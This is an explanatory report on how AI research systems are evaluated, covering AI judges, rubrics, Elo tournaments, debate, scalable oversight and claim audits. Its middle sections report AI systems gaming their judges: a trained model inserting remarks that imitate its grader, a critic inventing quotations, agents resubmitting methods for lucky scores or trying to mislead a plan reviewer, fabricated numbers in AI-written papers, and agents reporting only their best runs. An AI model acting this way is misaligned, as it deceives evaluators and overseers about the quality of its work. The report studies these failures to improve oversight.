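AI systems produce far more than the available experts can rate, so developers often use AI judges, which can grade thousands of reports overnight. But a judge that misreads one kind of report will misread it every time. It may also share mistakes with the system it grades, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists three other known biases of AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers they wrote themselves.

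### Grading with a rubric

A rubric splits a judgement into smaller questions and gives each a weight. In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to grade discoveries that have no answer key. They gave AI agents the data from 40 published studies in ten fields and a neutral research goal, but withheld the studies' conclusions. For each claim an agent made, an AI judge answered 29 questions, such as whether the agent had ruled out a simpler explanation. Each answer earned all, half or none of the available points. An agent's score on a task depended mainly on its two best claims.

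| What the judge graded | Points available | Share the four agents earned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a reader can trace from data to claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in the data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Support from independent data | 10 | Under 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 29–33% |

The four agents averaged between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and chance could explain the difference between any two of them. The similar scores are unsurprising because all four agents ran on the same mid-range model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off. For the same reason, the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The totals also depend heavily on how the six parts are weighted. The average claim from one agent, Claude Code, scored about 50 points, but would have scored about 37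 if the parts had counted equally.

The low marks for controls are fairly believable, because a judge can check the agent's code for them. In one task, the data contained spikes that looked like a new physical effect but could have come from the method of interpolating between measurements. An agent could tell which only by trying another method. The near-zero marks for independent data are partly due to the benchmark, since some tasks offered no second data set. The high marks for novelty deserve more doubt, because even human experts often miss an idea's source unless they search for it.

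Nobody has yet compared these grades with those of human experts, although Yang and colleagues plan to. A single judge, a compressed version of the model GLM-5.1, made all of the roughly 21,000 judgements, which makes the scoring easier to repeat but doesn't ensure that it is accurate. Each agent attempted each task once.

### Ranking by tournament

Instead of grading each hypothesis separately, a judge can compare two at a time and pick the better one. The Elo system, which chess players use, turns the results into ratings. If one hypothesis leads another by *d* points, its expected win rate is

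1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected win rate is 1/1.316, or about 76%. After each match, the ratings change according to

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. With *K* = 32, the favourite in this example would gain about 8 points for winning and lose about 24 for losing. *SciArena* (2025) notes that ratings calculated this way depend on the order of the matches. Ratings from different tournaments aren't directly comparable either, unless the tournaments share the same tasks, tools, prompts, budget and starting ratings, according to *DataTrace* (2026).

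Both formulas use only the match results, which the judge decides, and not whether a hypothesis is true, so a tournament among a hundred false hypotheses would still produce a winner. If a judge picked the more detailed of two hypotheses 76% of the time, whether or not it was true, detailed hypotheses would end up about 200 points ahead. Further matches would only measure this preference more precisely.

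Google's AI Co-Scientist uses such a tournament to rank its own hypotheses. One agent compares them through simulated scientific debates, others revise them, and the system passes on what it learns from the wins and losses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top ratings kept rising with computing time across 203 research goals. On 15 of these goals, the system's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the "best guess" of human experts. However, Co-Scientist's own tournament produced all these ratings, so the increase may reflect a better fit to the AI judge's preferences rather than better science.

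Gottweis and colleagues therefore checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the ranking contains information about quality, but measuring how much the ranking added would require comparing that figure with the accuracy of an answer picked at random from the same tournament. The judge may also have partly memorized the answers to these questions, which it could not have done for an open research question.

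In a second check, experts rated hypotheses for 11 open problems without knowing which AI system had produced them, and gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact. This compared different systems, so it doesn't show that hypotheses with higher tournament ratings are better than others from the same tournament. A laboratory could test this by trying a few hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of one tournament.

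### Scoring the process before the result is in

When a result will take years to arrive, evaluators can still grade how well the system conducted its investigation. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from the company Apodex, scores whether a system uses tools correctly (Tools), fixes its mistakes (Repair), weighs rival hypotheses (Alternatives), stays consistent over many steps (Coherence), supports its claims (Evidence) and states where they stop applying (Scope). The initials spell TRACES, which is also the name of the company's benchmark.

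The judges read a log of what the system did, without seeing the outcome, the system's name or its private reasoning. One judge proposes a grade and quotes steps from the log in support, a second argues for a different grade, and a third settles any disagreement. For example, an agent that builds a model of a protein gets no marks for evidence if it claims the model works without testing it on new data. It gets half marks if it runs that test, and full marks if it also compares the result with simple baselines. If the agent made up a tool's output, the whole run is void.

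Wang and colleagues compared these scores with the measurable outcomes of 409 runs. The rank correlation was 0.51 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. It was 0.65 for tasks about training and running language models but only 0.24 for designing capsids, the virus shells that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Capsid design is much closer to laboratory science, so process scores are probably better at catching careless work than at predicting which careful project will succeed.

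Apodex has an interest in these results because it designed the score, the benchmark, and a system that, by its own account, beat the best published results on capsid design by 7%. An outside group would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on it.

### Testing the judge

Evaluators can test an AI judge by giving it work known to be sound and copies of that work with one error added, then counting how often it accepts each. These two rates are the *a* and *b* in the formula from the opening section, so together with the base rate they give the share of accepted claims that are true.

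Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, demonstrated the procedure with a student experiment in organic chemistry. She gave ChatGPT one correct set of results and five versions with a planted error, each in a new conversation. Each time, she first asked for a routine evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the first request and all five after the second message.

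One of the errors ChatGPT missed at first was a volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It accepted the figure, adjusted the rest of its calculation to fit, and reported a believable yield of 51.2%. After the second message it noticed the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Evaluations should therefore score finding an error separately from correcting it. They should also include correct results, because a judge that objects to everything will find every planted error. When the results were correct, ChatGPT kept its calculation but raised some speculative doubts.

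The demonstration is exploratory. Lavinda ran each conversation once, graded the answers herself knowing which were which, and could not tell which model the free ChatGPT website was using. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To measure the detection and false-alarm rates to within ten percentage points each, an evaluator would need about a hundred flawed samples and a hundred sound ones. The samples should resemble what the judge will see in use, since planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Evaluators can then use the measured rates to correct the judge's totals statistically.

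### Debate, critique and decomposition

A judge will miss some errors when it grades a system that knows much more than it does. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for weaker judges, human or AI, to supervise stronger systems, usually with the stronger systems' help.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise a strong model. Two copies of the model argue for opposite answers to a question and rebut each other over several rounds, and then the judge picks a side. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. For example, one debater might state the sum of 1,024 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up, and the other might dispute it. The first debater must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the second picks the half it thinks is wrong. They split that half in the same way and continue until,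 after ten rounds, only one number is left, which the judge can look up.

Irving and colleagues proved a more general result, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a large class that computer scientists believe includes many questions such a judge could never answer alone. Real debaters and judges make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't establish how well debate works in practice.

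Critique is a simpler method in which one model answers, another points out flaws in the answer, and the judge decides. Researchers usually compare both methods with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

Iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes briefly, uses recursive decomposition instead of a contest. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets a model's answers to those, and combines them. For example, to judge whether a clinical trial shows that a drug works, a person could ask whether the researchers assigned patients at random and whether the analysis included all of them. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model can help with harder questions. However, small errors in the answers can add up.

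### How weaker judges did in experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges said which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. In other versions, a single consultant argued for one statement, or several judges voted.

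| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly improved people's judgments, but partly because their initial accuracy was so low. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. With only about a hundred participants in each of the five human experiments (507 in total), 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from guessing. The weighted vote did better. The AI judges started much higher, and their results were mixed. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

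Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles, and let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, they used macro-F1, an average that counts both kinds equally. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs of stronger and weaker models, and made no measurable difference in two other pairs.

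In the three successful pairs, the critic was much better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the criticism without checking it. This pattern is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals, so the method can use less computation.

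Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, with the share it accepted falling by 7 to 10 points. That can matter a lot when true claims are rare. If the reviewer in the opening section accepted 12% of false claims instead of 20%, the share of accepted claims that are true would rise from 31% to 43%.

None of this shows that the methods will keep working as the gap between judge and system grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tried four oversight games, including debate, with players of different strengths. Debate did best for a given gap in Elo rating, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as its opponent got stronger.

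### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate works on the list of numbers because the honest debater always knows which half is wrong. In a real argument, the honest debater may not know where the error is. A dishonest debater could present a 2,000-step proof so convoluted that neither side can find its one false step. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong but still be unable to identify that step. The judge can't reject the proof just because someone calls it suspicious, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound proof. Researchers call this the *obfuscated-argument problem*.

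Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed two responses. One, doubly-efficient debate (2023), is designed so that an honest debater with modest computing power can win against an opponent with far more. It helps only if the honest debater can produce an honest argument with that modest computing power.

In prover–estimator debate, introduced in 2025, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then has to choose a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator can cast doubt on a flawed proof without finding the false step. If it gives each step of a 2,000-step proof a 99.9% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole proof has only about a 14% chance of being right. A prover who can't locate the false step either will find it hard to show that any one of these estimates is wrong.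 The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that an honest argument not depend on very small differences in these probabilities. A long chain of steps that all have to be right may fail this condition.

These are theoretical results, and the experiments above did not test either protocol. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so errors may become easier or harder to expose as models improve.

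### How closely these tasks resemble research

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, so these experiments differ from actual research in several ways. In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so a debater could settle a question with a good quotation. Carro and colleagues' review of that work found that debate beat consultancy under these conditions. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

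In a debate about an open scientific question, the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Both may be wrong, and the evidence that would settle the question may not exist yet. For example, a critic in a debate about the leukaemia drug KIRA6 could point out that it blocks proteins besides its intended target. The laboratory would then know which experiment to run next, but neither debater could supply the result.

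The programming and puzzle tasks are closer to research in one respect, because the judge sees everything and has to find the flaw. But they are unusually clear-cut, since every answer is either right or wrong. Success on them is decent evidence that a critic can help someone check a calculation or code, but much weaker evidence that it can help them judge whether a mechanism is plausible or a question is worth asking.

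### Why training wears a judge out

A judge that passes every test can still fail once developers train a system to score well with it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. For example, a judge might accept only 5% of wrong answers, all of which confidently declare the problem faulty. Because training rewards this claim whenever the judge accepts it, eventually nearly every wrong answer makes it and the judge accepts nearly all of them, although the judge has not changed.

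*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The training used only the judge's scores, but the researchers knew the right answers and could measure accuracy. The scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

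The researchers then added a critic, trained alongside the model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the model's answer. The highest accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed high for much more of the training. This helps because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

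The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, and when the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Limits of up to 150 words curbed this behavior, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

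They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, but the judge became unreliable sooner than when it graded solutions one at a time. Elo tournaments rely on the same kind of comparison, so this is a reason not to train a system on its tournament ratings. Rubrics carry a similar risk. Yang and colleagues want agents to improve themselves repeatedly using their rubric scores, which would optimize the agents against the judge before anyone has compared it with experts. Evaluators need to keep testing a judge on the system's latest output, not just once before training.

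### Automated researchers with measurable goals

Hidden tests can limit this problem when researchers can measure what they want. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project, published in August, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct bad behaviour in smaller models. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one graphics chip, saw its score and tried again.

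The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved on every one. The agents never saw the test questions. A further benchmark was hidden from them entirely, and a separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. For all ten problems, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

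A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The real number may be higher, because the monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Some of the benchmarks also use AI judges, so the project did not avoid them entirely. The scoring was under less optimization pressure than in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because although the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, nobody trained them to raise their scores.

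Twenty-eight human researchers proposed ideas for seven problems, and the best methods also beat their ideas on all seven. This comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after each result, while the humans had one attempt. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to problems that people already know how to measure. A similar design could work in a laboratory science if researchers withheld some experimental results from the system and used them only for the final score. For a question that nobody has investigated, they would have to run those experiments first.

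## Rerunning the work and auditing single claims

Human reviewers and AI judges mostly assess what a system has written about its work. Evaluators can also repeat the work, or check individual statements in a report against their sources (a *claim audit*).

A *reproduction* obtains the same result from the same data and code, which shows that the result follows from them. A *replication* obtains a consistent result from new data or a new experiment, which shows that the result was not peculiar to the first data set. A replication may also expose errors in the original measurements that a reproduction would repeat.

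*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a reproduction and a partial replication of one of its system's findings. The developers gave the system data on gene activity in the brains of ageing mice. It proposed that certain neurons become vulnerable with age because they make less of a group of enzymes called flippases, which exposes a signal that attracts the brain's immune cells. The developers reproduced the finding by having an agent test it five more times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. They then replicated the pattern in gene activity using mouse data from another research group, where they found the same changes, though smaller ones. Neither check showed that immune cells remove these neurons.

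### Why a rerun can come out differently

An AI agent may give different outputs for the same input, which ordinary software usually does not. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random. A one-word difference between two runs may lead the agent to choose different analyses.

Developers can switch off the random choice, but the hardware can still cause differences. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would give 100 if added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers were added first. Graphics chips split long sums in different ways, and the tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

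The company that runs the model may update or withdraw it between runs. Search results also change, and if they now include a paper about the first run, the second run is no longer independent.

An agent may also take a different route to the answer. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate Kosmos runs may not reach the same discoveries, and that the wording of the objective affects the direction of the research. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent made twelve attempts to replicate results from four papers. The attempts recorded 158 targets in total and met all of them, but they split the papers into targets differently and varied in how closely they matched the published numbers.

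The choice of analysis method can change a result substantially. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study of AI agents in astronomy described in a report by iXBT, analysed one data set in twelve ways, all fixed in advance. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published figure of about 2.70. The match depended on a small correction to the stars' parallax, the apparent shift in position that astronomers use to measure distance. A star with a parallax of 0.20 thousandths of an arcsecond seems to be 5 kiloparsecs away, but adding the correction of 0.02 reduces that to about 4.5. The original paper stated this correction, but the agents did not recognise that it mattered until they saw its effect. The researchers also found that 11 of 13 *Nature* papers contained ambiguities that left the method of analysis uncertain.

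### What should recur

A successful rerun should reach the same conclusion and find an effect of about the same size, though the text, code and order of the steps can differ. Evaluators need to decide beforehand how close the numbers must be, since it is easy to call almost any result close enough after seeing it.

In a reproduction, the margin should usually be narrow because the data are the same. A replication has new data, so chance alone will make its result differ somewhat. If the two studies estimate effects *d*₁ and *d*₂ with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the difference between them is roughly compatible with chance when

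|*d*₁ − *d*₂| < 2√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

Suppose the first study finds that a drug slows cell growth by 30%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the second finds 15%, with a standard error of 9. The difference is 15 points and the limit is about 21, so the studies are compatible. The second result would not be statistically significant on its own, but calling it a failed replication would be wrong because it is too imprecise to show much either way.

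Agreement between a few runs of the same agent is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a 55% chance of supporting a claim in each run would still support it in five runs out of five about 5% of the time. The runs also use the same model, so they can repeat its mistakes. In the Kosmos checks, the agent was given the claim to test, which is easier than arriving at it independently.

### The Kosmos audit

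Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or the code behind it. To check the accuracy of these statements, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 of them from three reports. They call the reports representative but do not describe a random draw. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* gives the number as 850, but the paper's figure is 102.

The developers sorted the statements into those based on data analysis, those based on the literature, and interpretations that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and marked it as supported or refuted. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear or lacked information, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite answer. These clarifications may have made the score slightly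 higher than it would be for ordinary readers of a report, who see only the unclear version.

| Type of statement | Supported | Count that fits this percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because statements from the same report can share an error. The intervals also don't cover reports that the developers did not choose. Still, the gap between interpretation and the other two types is unlikely to be due to chance.

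Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low figure to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The experts also noticed that it overstated its claims. But some of the gap would exist even if Kosmos interpreted results as well as it analysed them, because an interpretation depends on earlier statements. If it needs one statement from the data and one from the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 70% of the time. The final inference would then have to be sound about 82% of the time to reach 58%, so accumulated errors could explain much of the difference.

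In one of Kosmos's showcased discoveries, the interpretation went further than the evidence. Kosmos was studying a genetic variant that seems to protect against type 2 diabetes. It checked whether five nearby genes were known targets of any of 12 regulatory proteins, and found one significant match, with a *p*-value of 0.042. From this and other results, it proposed "a plausible protective pathway" in the pancreas. Rerunning the analysis would presumably give 0.042 again, so the data statement would pass an audit. But with 12 independent tests and no correction for their number, at least one *p*-value would fall below 0.05 by chance 46% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues found independent evidence that one of the genes is involved in diabetes, which makes the proposal more credible but does not establish the whole pathway.

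The 57.9% rate for interpretations is the most important number in the audit for judging discovery, because the new idea is usually in the interpretation. Statements about the data describe what the scientist already had, and statements from the literature repeat what other people already knew. The overall rate of 79.4% also depends on the mix of statements, so adding routine facts to a report would raise it without making the discovery any more likely to be true.

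### Checking AI-written papers against their code

A claim audit can also cover every number in a paper if an agent does the checking. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent extract the numerical results and figure labels from 144 AI-written papers and compare them with the accompanying code, running it when necessary. Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. The paper counts a claim as fabricated whenever it does not match the code or its output, so the 21.2% includes honest mistakes.

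Most of the fabrications involved experiments that differed from the paper's description, most often because the code used simulated or fixed values in place of part of the experiment. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, the conference for AI-authored work, reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its script had started from 0.85 and added random noise. Rerunning the script would have given about the same meaningless number, so a person or program has to read the code as well as run it.

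Human experts reviewed the fabrications that two agents had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags from Claude Code (1.4% false alarms) and 270 of the 337 from OpenAI's Codex (20% false alarms). Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms, but Codex found almost twice as many confirmed fabrications in the same papers. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code missed at least 47% of the fabrications, and the true fabrication rate is well above 21.2%.

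AI reviewers at Agents4Science, who read only the text, overlooked more than 85% of the fabrications that the audit detected. Of the accepted papers with code, 59.3% contained at least one fabrication. A study of 936 research projects by AI agents also found that running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*.

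Reading the code or rerunning it may not reveal results that a system left out. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found that two AI research agents sometimes repeated an experiment and reported only the best outcome, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. The reported run may still be reproducible, so the evaluator needs a log of all the runs.

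### Agents that reproduce published research

People have always been able to check published results this way, but it takes a lot of work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out that recent efforts in the social sciences needed hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible fraction of the literature. Researchers have therefore tested whether agents can do the checking.

CORE-Bench (2024) gave agents the code from published papers and asked them to rerun it and recover the results. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) set the much harder task of replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. It reported an average score of 21.0% for the best agent, which ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that models did not yet outperform researchers with machine-learning PhDs. That model is now several generations old, so the score is mainly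 of historical interest. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench.

CORE-Bench included only papers whose results its designers could reproduce from the released code. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference that had released different amounts of material. For each paper, they set in advance one result to be reproduced, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of images, along with a tolerance and a computing budget. For each number an agent reported, an AI auditor looked for the run that produced it, and gave no credit if the number was copied from the paper.

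| What the original researchers released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

These rates probably understate what the strongest systems can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested four relatively cheap models and ran each only once per paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents gave up early. For comparison, one researcher reported in 2019 reproducing 162 of a different set of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

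The auditor also made mistakes. When human graders checked its verdicts, its F1 score for successful reproductions was 0.82. F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that the auditor found. If the two shares were equal, 18% of the successes it reported would be false.

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is therefore weak evidence against the paper. Suppose 90% of published results are sound, and an agent reproduces 45% of the sound ones and none of the others, which gives an overall success rate of about 41%. After a failed attempt, the chance that the result is sound is still

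(0.90 × 0.55) / (0.90 × 0.55 + 0.10) ≈ 83%.

In a larger rerun that reached the news, researchers at SAI Labs had agents test 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), of which 92 contained at least five testable claims. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the agents reproduced "more than two" claims in only 34 of those papers, while Inc. Russia gives the threshold as more than two in five. The second seems more likely, because both accounts give the next threshold as a percentage, with the agents reproducing over 80% of the claims in eight papers. Neither account reports how often the agents failed to reproduce sound results, so these figures do not measure the share of ICML research that is wrong.

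Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, helped organise a larger effort that shows how far such verdicts can vary. In 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to record their work claim by claim. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that an automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a false or disputed claim in 23%, and judged 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, which was sensible because a false alarm could damage a researcher's reputation.

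Future tests may make copying harder. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks in which an agent has to run a paper's experiments to recreate its missing figure. Only the judge sees the original figure.

### Automatic searches for errors

Some mistakes can be found without rerunning the work. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated numbers. The checker found an average of 4.7 errors per paper, just over half of them mathematical. In NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

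Human experts reviewed 316 of the suspected errors and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. If the same share applied to the 2025 papers, the average would fall from 5.9 to about 4.9 errors per paper. The checker will also have missed some errors, so the true average would be higher than that. False alarms alone probably do not explain the rise since 2021, because the same checker examined both years. But papers may have become longer, with more places for errors to occur. Most of the errors were minor, so the count is weak evidence of how many papers reached a false conclusion.

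Authors can use such tools before they publish. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said it had led them to run more experiments.

A disagreement may also mean that the accepted answer is wrong. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, found that an AI model's boiling-point predictions kept conflicting with a reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database.

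### A robot that repeated cancer experiments

The studies above rerun calculations, but Roper and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, partly automated the replication of laboratory experiments. Their software searched 12,260 papers for statements about how drugs change gene activity in breast cancer cells, and the researchers selected 74 statements of particular medical interest. Two teams then tested these on two kinds of breast cancer cell using Eve, a laboratory robot and successor to the yeast robot Adam.

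They found significant evidence that 43 of the 74 results (58%) could be repeated under the same conditions, and that 22 (30%) held up across teams or conditions. The other results could still be correct, since some may have depended on a different cell type or dose, and some experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. The 74 statements were not a random sample, so 30% is not an estimate for cancer biology as a whole. Each statement was simple enough to turn into a standard experiment, but most explanations that AI systems propose will not be.

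### How to sample claims from a long report

A discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims on average. Evaluators who don't have time to check every claim in a report can check a carefully chosen sample. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. One person lists and numbers all the claims. This person also marks the type of each claim and whether the main conclusion depends on it.
2. The evaluators decide how many claims to check and what will count as support, then draw the sample at random. They do this before the people who will check the claims have read the report. Otherwise the checkers may pick claims that are easy to check, which makes the report look better, or claims that look suspicious, which makes it look worse.
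3. The sample includes every claim that the conclusion cannot do without, or as many of them as the budget allows. The rest of the sample comes from each type of claim separately, so that the few interpretations do not get lost among routine facts.
4. Experts first try to confirm each claim without seeing the system's code or citations, as in the Kosmos audit. They then check whether the cited source supports it. They can answer "cannot tell", and the evaluators report those answers separately.
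5. The evaluators report the result for the essential claims, the result for each type, and an overall estimate with its uncertainty.

The overall estimate has to allow for the fact that the evaluators checked a larger share of some types than of others. If type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the claims in the report, and the experts supported a share *s*ᵢ of those they checked, then

overall support = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

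For example, suppose a report contains 10 essential claims, 150 routine ones and 50 interpretations that are not essential. The evaluators check all 10 essential claims and 30 of each other type. The experts support 27 of the 30 routine claims (90%) and 15 of the 30 interpretations (50%). Routine claims make up three quarters of the 200 non-essential claims, so the estimated share supported is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Pooling the 60 answers without these weights would give 70%, because interpretations are overrepresented in the sample. If the experts refute one of the 10 essential claims, the conclusion no longer stands as written, however good the other figures are.

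Claims that come from the same analysis can all be wrong for the same reason, so it is better to sample claims from many analyses than to check ten numbers from one table. For a simple random sample from a long report, about 60 independent claims are enough to estimate a support rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 are needed to get within 5 points. Finding no false claims in a sample does not prove that the report has none. If 10% of the claims were false, a random sample of 30 would contain no false claims about 4% of the time.

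## Records that let outsiders trace a result

If researchers did not save the prompts, the failed runs or the exact data, an auditor may be able to check the published result but not how it was produced. The best-known case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but formal checking cannot settle where the ideas came from, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

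### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

By 22 August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, and planned to rewrite the proof more elegantly before publishing. On 1 September OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, and by 5 September it had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge published late on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its result the next day.

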